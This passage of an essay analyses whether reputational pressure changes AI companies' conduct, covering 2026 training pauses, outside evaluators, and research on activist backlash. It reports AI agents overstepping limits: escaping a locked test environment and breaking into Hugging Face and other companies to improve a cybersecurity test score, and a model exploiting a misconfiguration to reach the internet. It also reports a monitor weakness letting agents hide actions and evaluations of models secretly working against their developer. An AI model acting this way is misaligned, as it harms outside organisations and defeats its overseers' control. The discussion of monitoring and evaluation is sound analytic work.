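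There is little evidence that the change hurt Anthropic. It came in the same week as the Pentagon dispute, which won the company new customers. The institute urged Anthropic to restore the promise but still ranked it first, with the same C+ as before and the highest grade of any company for its safety framework.

The limits Anthropic defended in that dispute were also narrower than many admirers assumed. Reports later linked its models to an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but he said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision.

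By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither company said what should trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such a promise requires nothing of a developer until its competitors agree, and critics would struggle to show that anyone had broken it.

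## Whether pressure can win a costly concession

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training without waiting for rivals to do the same, and OpenAI later held back a new model. Delays like these are the hardest available test of reputational pressure, because they set a company back in a race with its rivals. But the companies also had a reason to slow down besides criticism, since their own AI systems had been breaking into other organisations' computers.

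| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks |
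| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman matches his pledge to admit outside evaluators |
| 15 September | Mark Zuckerberg implies that the industry doesn't need to slow down |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent reaches the internet, and OpenAI begins an 11-day pause |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |
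| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs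 and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. At that rate, OpenAI would spend roughly another $20 million on monitoring for every $100 million it spent on computing for that work. That expense continues after training resumes, so it could eventually exceed the cost of the two-week pause.

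The company said it was slowing down because of the attack and because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. Its announcement didn't mention critics or regulators, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company was under increased scrutiny at the time.

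The second pause was shorter but covered more of the work on OpenAI's most capable models, including training, evaluation and internal use with tools. OpenAI said a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then used teams of agents to attack its defences, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days, about a third of the period between OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack and 1 October. OpenAI lost less than 25 days of progress because some work continued throughout the first pause.

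Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October, but internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI was already selling the previous version, so it gave up only the extra revenue the new one would have earned. It could also still learn from the model internally, so holding back the release didn't necessarily slow its research.

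Anthropic gave up less. After finding that its Claude models had also broken into real organisations during tests, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity tests run with outside companies. But it kept building more capable models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one unreleased model finished training in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

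### Incidents, law and money

The attacks themselves are the simplest explanation for the pauses. OpenAI's agents caused the most serious incident, and OpenAI stopped the most work. Anthropic had less severe incidents and stopped less work. Google and xAI don't appear to have announced a comparable attack or pause.

A company could also have chosen a two-week pause out of self-interest. Even in a race, pausing for half a month is worthwhile if it removes a 17% chance of a second attack that would stop training for three months, since the expected delay from that attack is also about half a month (0.17 × 3 ≈ 0.5). But part of the three-month delay might come from angry officials, staff and customers, so a company that pauses out of prudence may still be protecting its reputation.

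The September pause makes it easier to separate the two. OpenAI says the pause began around 20 September, but the public didn't hear about it until about five days later, so public criticism of that escape can't have caused the pause. OpenAI may still have feared criticism if it carried on and the story came out. The Associated Press connected the pause to a different disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites in the summer, so the trigger isn't entirely certain.

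Campaigners are similarly hard to credit in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. The public didn't know about the test results, so nobody could have campaigned against the release because of them. The summer's criticism may have made OpenAI less willing to take the risk, but business customers would also have had good reason not to buy an agent that exceeds its authority.

Legal risk explains some of what OpenAI did. It told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Concealing a break-in from its victim would make any later lawsuit worse for OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was also investigating the industry, reportedly since before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

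No law required the companies to pause, though, and President Trump opposed a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". A company that cared only about pleasing the federal government would have fixed its security quietly and not called for the industry to slow down. Fear of courts and investigators can explain stronger containment, but it doesn't explain Amodei's essay well.

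Commercial interest explains the essay better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was trying to reassure other companies, but the same reasoning means that Anthropic could ask for a slowdown without expecting to fall behind.

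Other executives' reactions partly fit this explanation. Zuckerberg, whose company was trying to catch up, didn't see the need for an industry-wide slowdown. Neither did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies train on. Musk's company was also behind, but he wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. His agreement therefore didn't require his researchers to do anything differently.

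Investors in Anthropic's share offering might pay more for a company that looked responsible and less likely to cause a disaster, but they would also be buying into its growth. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with American regulators by the time of the essay. Calling publicly for everyone to slow down while continuing to train models would suit a company trying to satisfy investors on both counts, but it would equally suit one whose leader was sincerely worried and thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

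Zuckerberg's position shows that a company can delay a model without supporting a slowdown. He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A developer that finds a serious fault may hold back a product because releasing it would be bad for business, whatever its chief executive thinks about the pace of AI.

### Staff, peers and conviction

The employees' letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200. The letter is unlikely to have caused the pauses that followed, because by 30 July, two days after it appeared, Altman had already said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. Managers may have known that colleagues were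 collecting signatures, but they also had a security breach to deal with.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter didn't ask the companies to pause. Senior executives signed it, including Amodei. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and said it expected that the world would need to slow AI down "at some point in the future". Staff and managers could make this request together without giving anything up.

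The letter may have had more effect on what the heads of the companies were willing to say. Amodei took the title and central idea of his essay from it, and linked to it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman, replying to the essay, wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks". In about six weeks, OpenAI went from saying publicly that it would need to slow down some day to saying that it needed to now. But in that time it also found that Astra might be critically dangerous, so the letter can't be the only reason for the change.

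Amodei was also under pressure from former employees. Jacob Coxon's resignation over the risk of human extinction had made news days before the essay, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) connects the essay to departures from Anthropic. An essay that answered Coxon's concerns would reassure people who were thinking of following him. But Amodei had signed the July letter before Coxon left, so the resignation more plausibly affected the essay's timing than the opinion it expressed.

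Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

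He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying the models for longer, but that by 2026 they could use extra time well. This position is coherent, but it also suited Anthropic, which was well behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead by the time he thought slowing down made sense.

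Altman's reaction to the attack is some evidence that feelings mattered too. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said soon afterwards that companies might have to slow AI down so that society could protect itself. But executives can be frightened by their own systems without being ashamed of them. Such fear would lead a company to fix its security even if nobody were watching, so evidence of sincere alarm at OpenAI weakens the case that critics brought about the pauses.

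The incidents therefore best explain the pauses, and pressure probably affected how long they lasted and how much the companies said about them. The calls for a slowdown are harder to explain, because conviction, commercial interest and the mood among staff all gave Anthropic reason to support one. Separating these explanations would require a case in which Amodei slowed down even though doing so was clearly bad for Anthropic's business.

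### What a rival could do that outsiders could not

Amodei's essay did get one quick result. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it followed its own safety practices, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Campaigners, legislators and scientists had asked for more outside scrutiny for years, but none had obtained such a broad promise from OpenAI within hours.

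A competitor has advantages in applying pressure that outsiders lack. Altman couldn't dismiss Amodei as someone who didn't understand the technology or the business, and Anthropic had already accepted the burden it wanted OpenAI to accept. Paul Berg credited the success of the moratorium on recombinant DNA to similar restraint by the people who called for it, who would themselves lose by it. Refusing would also have made OpenAI look worse than its main competitor for staff.

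In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies "become much more interested" in that practice. He calls this a race to the top and says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

Amodei has a motive to believe this, since it justifies building frontier AI to improve the rest of the industry, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. A rival would then overestimate how much recruits care about it, but the mechanism could still work because the rival responds to what recruits say, whether or not they mean it.

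The other companies' replies show the limits of a rival's influence. Altman agreed to admit evaluators, which Anthropic had done, but neither company set a limit on how fast it would improve its models. Amodei had said that his second step, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, would need government help because some kinds of coordination raise legal problems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay but, like Musk, made no matching commitment at the time.

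Rivals can copy each other's easy concessions without any agreement, but each has a reason to keep racing when another slows down. Axios described the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain from joint restraint but has a reason to cheat. Suppose two companies each get 10 points if both slow down and nothing if both race. If one secretly races while the other slows down, the one racing gets 12 and the other loses 8. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does.

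Evaluators could change that calculation. If they have a 75% chance of catching a cheat, and the honest company starts racing again when they do, cheating is worth only 0.25 × 12 = 3 points, less than the 10 points from keeping the agreement. But if the chance is only 10%, cheating is worth 0.90 × 12 = 10.8 points, and the agreement fails. Amodei called evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, so the terms on which companies admitted them matter a good deal. However, evaluators wouldn't persuade a company that would rather race than slow down with everyone else, and Holden Karnofsky thinks there are several such companies.

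### What evaluators were allowed to see

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. It was voluntary, and Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg had questioned the need for a slowdown, but the accord set no limit on how fast companies could train models.

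The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open in the talks, and on 15 October it announced that six people from METR had started work. They had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

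Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything openly because some information would help criminals or competitors. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic had also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations and that the two already ran a joint business group. An evaluator has a reason to soften bad news if publishing it could lose them a valuable customer. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they examine. METR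 accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models.

OpenAI took longer, and dismissed three safety researchers while it was still negotiating. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but METR chooses what to look for in it.

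In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but argued that this fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord may have made the retreat easier, since OpenAI could say it had kept that weaker promise. In December Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic hadn't provided fully employee-like access either.

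Even with limited access, outside evaluators can find problems a company would rather not publicize. In a pilot earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using. The evaluators hadn't verified the fixes when the findings came out on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

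### Whether Anthropic slowed down

METR published a separate study of Anthropic on 5 November, based on about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate comes from an index that combines many test scores, so progress may have been slower on messier work that tests don't capture. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

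At that rate, Anthropic would have to cut its pace by about 47% (1 − 1/1.9) to return to its earlier speed. METR's figures can't show whether Amodei's essay made any difference, because most of the period they cover came before it, though one of the models finished training around the time the essay appeared or soon after. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow the company over the next year, so if Anthropic slows down, it will probably be because it chooses to or because a law makes it.

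METR's access also shows how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the acceleration could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, though a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

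Anthropic did let METR publish some unflattering conclusions. METR thought the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic published its essays, which suited a prospectus, in the same season, so investors could at least compare them with METR's findings.

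Later in November Amodei went further on legislation and proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He wanted to let states pass stricter rules in most areas, which would give them more freedom than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated privately. He said Anthropic had voluntarily taken some first steps towards this framework. But he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.

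## Whether pressure backfires

Pressure backfires when it makes a company's conduct, or the wider situation, worse than it would have been without pressure. This could happen if, as Johnston warns, companies punished for candour learn to hide things. Critics of shaming also fear that it drives careful people out of AI companies, provokes defiance, discredits the movement behind it or encourages violence. Much of the evidence for these fears comes from pressure over other issues, such as human rights and climate change.

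### Who leaves when the work becomes shameful

People who already fear AI are the most likely to feel ashamed of building it, because they share the critics' standards. If they resign and everyone else stays, the company becomes less careful but barely slows down. In an online discussion about discouraging people from working at AI companies, one commenter guessed that doing so would slow progress by 1% and reduce awareness of AI risk in the field by 10%. The commenter had no data for either figure, but the objection depends on how the two effects compare.

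Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away. Slowing progress by 1% adds about 0.6 months. Let *m* be the amount by which one extra month reduces the risk of catastrophe, and *B* the amount by which worried staff reduce it by being there. If a 10% loss of awareness removes 10% of that benefit, the departures do more harm than good when

0.10*B* > 0.6*m*, or *B* > 6*m*.

The trade is therefore bad if all the worried staff do more good than a six-month delay would. Rohin Shah, who rates the safety teams' influence highly, could easily believe that. Someone who thinks safety staff mainly reassure officials and improve the product would disagree. If their work makes catastrophe more likely on balance, *B* is negative, and their departure helps both by causing a delay and by ending that work.

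A different guess about the slowdown reverses the answer. The defender of frowning upon massive scaling guessed that a partial refusal by researchers could bring a five-year delay. Even if that halved awareness of the risk, it would do net harm only if worried staff did more good than a ten-year delay (0.5*B* > 60*m*, so *B* > 120*m*). There is little evidence for either guess, but METR's finding that AI was driving most of the acceleration at Anthropic makes a large slowdown from resignations less plausible than it was in 2022.

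An earlier essay, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, similarly argued that researchers who avoided any work that might speed up AI were isolating themselves from the rest of the field in return for a minor delay.

The best evidence that stigma selects for less scrupulous workers comes from outside AI. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2020) combines Swiss wage data with a laboratory experiment. Jobs that people considered immoral paid more, and in the laboratory the participants who cared least about acting morally were the most willing to do such work. Stigma therefore seems to raise an employer's wage costs and change who wants to work there. A frontier developer can afford the higher pay more easily than most employers.

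Nobody has measured whether public pressure backfires by driving cautious employees out of AI companies. Among the safety-minded people who left OpenAI in 2024, those who gave a reason mostly blamed the company's conduct. Not all of them left the industry; Jan Leike, for example, went to Anthropic. The employees' letter of July 2026 is some evidence in favor of staying, since more than 1,000 people could speak as insiders only because they still worked there.

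Miller's supporters can reply that stigma would also affect less conscientious employees. An engineer who has never worried about extinction may still mind if his parents are ashamed of his job. An employee can also do more good by leaving than by staying, as Daniel Kokotajlo may have done when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract. The selection problem is smaller for conditional blame, because a worried employee can agree with a complaint about a missing safety test and stay to help correct the omission.

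### Why shamed governments defy their critics

Governments sometimes respond to criticism of their human rights records by becoming more defiant. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that this depends on the government's relationship with the critic. An ally's criticism threatens a relationship the government values and is hard to dismiss as malice. When a rival criticises, the government has less to lose by resisting, and its leader can win support at home by standing up to a hostile foreigner.

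Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, signed a harsh law against homosexuality in 2014, after Western governments condemned it. His spokesman said he wanted to sign in front of the international media to show Uganda's independence from Western pressure. But parliament had already passed the bill and it was popular, so he might have signed it anyway.

Terman and Erik Voeten found more systematic evidence in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018). They studied a United Nations process in which governments review one another's human rights records and say which recommendations they accept. Governments criticized their strategic partners less harshly, but they were more likely to accept criticism when it came from a partner. Accepting a recommendation is an easy concession, though, and doesn't show that a government then treated anyone better.

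Staff and customers can rally behind an AI company under pressure, much as citizens rally behind a government. Anthropic gained customers when it defied the Pentagon, so a company can also benefit from defying pressure to be less restrained. The result depended on whom the customers disliked more. Terman's work also suggests that a company will listen more readily to its own researchers, or to a rival with similar aims, than to people it regards as enemies. Altman's quick promise to match Amodei on outside evaluators fits this, though it is only one case.

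### Rival prestige and political money

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and they offer its developers the admiration that campaigners want to take away. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism, began online in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much early work on AI risk. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed many AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He claimed that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths a form of murder.

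A researcher whom campaigners call reckless can therefore find rich and famous people who call his work a moral duty. If he would feel shame only by accepting his critics' standard, these admirers give him a reason to reject that standard. The movement was partly a reaction to people who worried about AI, as its name and arguments show. But investors also stood to make a lot of money from AI and would probably have celebrated it without any provocation.

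Political spending followed in August 2025, when Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI bill. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compares such groups to the cryptocurrency industry's successful lobbying.

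Bores had proposed a law that threatened companies' business, with or without public shaming. Companies usually lobby against expensive rules, so the spending is weak evidence that shaming backfired. Shaming may have made donors angrier and more generous, but nobody has shown that it did.

Many companies also seem to be waiting for the criticism to pass. *The PR Backlash to Big Tech's Villain Era*, by a communications consultant who works with several AI companies, describes an industry that mostly declines to answer its critics. The consultant thinks companies expect their products to become so useful that people will buy them without being persuaded. Pressure has failed to improve these companies' behavior, but it hasn't made it worse.

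Polarisation would be more damaging, because a safety law is harder to pass once support for it is identified with one party. By mid-2026 the public showed little sign of polarising. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that political ideology had no effect on support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, and respondents in every country preferred safety to innovation. The American polls Wiblin cited found similar agreement between Republicans and Democrats.

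A result pooled across seven countries could hide a division in one of them, and parties can also move apart later. Republicans and Democrats differed much less over climate change in the 1990s than they did twenty years later, after their leaders had taken opposing sides. The American right is itself divided on AI. Trump rejected a slowdown, while Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

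### Accusing people whom others respect

When someone calls another person evil, onlookers have to decide which of the two is in the wrong. One of Miller's critics argued that they will usually side against the accuser if the accuser's movement has 1% support, and the movement will then lose the trust it needs to grow, whereas a movement that already has 90% support can win them over. He compared parts of India, where most people already think eating meat is wrong and disapproval seems to deter meat eaters, with places where militant vegans have mostly damaged their own standing. These were his impressions, and he cited no data.

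He thought AI campaigners had a special reason to be careful about whom they attack. Many people take the danger seriously only because leading AI scientists and company heads do, so a movement that denounces those scientists and executives as villains is attacking the people whose warnings best support its case.

Miller replied that most people already agreed with him and needed to learn that they were in the majority. A poll his critic had cited supports part of this, finding that 55% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and 12% disagreed. But someone can agree that the risk deserves attention without thinking that the people who build AI are evil, and Miller's contest depends on the second opinion.

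Accusing a chief executive, who is unlikely to be widely loved, is less risky than accusing an ordinary researcher or engineer, whom the public has no reason to dislike. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 28% of 2,000 American adults surveyed had an unfavourable opinion of Altman, 18% had a favourable one and 31% didn't know who he was. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

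A movement can also lose credibility by being wrong about dates. In 2023, some people worried about AI feared that if no catastrophe had come by 2028, the public would dismiss that year's warnings as hysteria just as the real danger was growing. Others expected AI to be so impressive by then that nobody would laugh at the warnings. The Hugging Face attack has since made them look less far-fetched. Specific forecasts are still risky, and Amodei's warning about rogue agents, which covered at most a year, will be easy to check in 2027.

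### Radical groups and their moderate allies

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property, mainly because they identified with it less. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less.

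Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg then tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate movement. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of a second group in the same movement. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Giving the second group a radical agenda had no such effect.

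Both results can be true, because a group that smashes windows may lose support and damage its cause while still making its politer allies look reasonable. The experiments measured the opinions people gave just after reading a short text, and those opinions may fade.

Surveys around real protests have found more favourable effects from radical tactics than the 2020 experiments did. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes surveys of 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week trying to block the motorway around London. The researchers found a positive effect on attitudes to Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, along with some signs of polarisation. They questioned the same people twice, so a change in who answered can't explain the result, but other news that week might.

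Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports no loss of support for climate policies in three more surveys of about 2,000 people each. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists but made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act.

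None of these studies tested AI campaigns. In the experiments, radical tactics made moderate demands look modest by contrast, but radical aims did not. This is a reason to doubt that a demand to ban AGI will have that effect on a demand for audits. The hunger strikers used an unusual tactic, but they harmed only themselves, so results about property damage may not apply to them. It is unclear how onlookers would classify Miller's proposal to ostracise AI workers, which isn't violent but is harsher than a policy demand.

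The contrast also depends on people knowing which group is which. Social Change Lab cautioned that the contrast may work best in large movements with a clear division between radicals and moderates. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, while PauseAI limits itself to lawful protest. But after the attack on Altman's home, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) introduced them together as anti-AI groups facing questions.

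### Extinction as a campaign message

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make Americans most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average.

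Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the threat to anything they have experienced, but acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

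This kind of test only ranks messages against one another, so the message in last place could still persuade people, or it could put them off. To show that talk of extinction backfires, researchers would need a comparison group that saw no message. Three messages is also a small sample for a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the extinction messages may also have scored lower because of their wording, although the researchers thought the theme mattered more.

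The test came nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so extinction might rank higher now. A campaign built on the winning themes could also leave catastrophic risks unaddressed. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to independent audits that also catch those risks, but they accept that it could lead only to age limits.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

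At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying kerosene and a document that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction". State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder.

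His case had not reached trial by the summer. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have helped him. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

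Two days after the firebomb, somebody fired a gun near Altman's house, and police arrested two people (The Next Web, *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack*, 2026). Some headlines called this a second attack on Altman, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* that it was unclear whether he was the target.

If the prosecutors are right about the document, the firebombing is direct evidence that someone who feared extinction from AI turned to violence. It doesn't show that campaigners' language caused him to. He could have heard the same warning from the industry. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. An attack days earlier had no obvious connection to fears of extinction. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman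 who supported a data centre, and the shooter left a note reading "No data centers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

Campaigners condemned the attack immediately. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord forum about two years earlier, but he had no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, and that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message.

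PauseAI argues that peaceful organisations make violence less likely, because frightened people with no lawful way to act may act alone. That is plausible, but the suspect had found such an organisation and, if the charges are true, attacked anyway. Nobody can count the people a peaceful group has talked out of violence. Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't blame the AI safety community but said that preventing radicalisation had to be an active effort, since people could see arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts.

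Supporters of the industry used the attack against its critics. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Altman said fear of AI was justified but asked people to tone down their rhetoric. He also mentioned an "incendiary article" about him and said he had been warned that it made things more dangerous for him, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Hints 'AI Anxiety' Behind Attack On His Home*. *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation of him days before. No public evidence connects the investigation to the suspect, but suggesting a link could make journalists and former employees more reluctant to criticise a named executive.

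No published survey seems to have measured how the attack changed opinion. Verasight ran a poll less than two weeks afterwards, but it can't show whether Altman gained sympathy because there are no answers to the same question from before the attack. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, described a generational divide in the reaction, though people who post about an attack aren't a representative sample.

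Research on American protests in the 1960s suggests that violence can backfire on campaigners. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 presidential election. He used rainfall to help separate cause from coincidence, because rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Nonviolent protests made nearby counties more Democratic. But Wasow studied unrest in many cities, and a single firebomb that injured nobody may affect voters much less.

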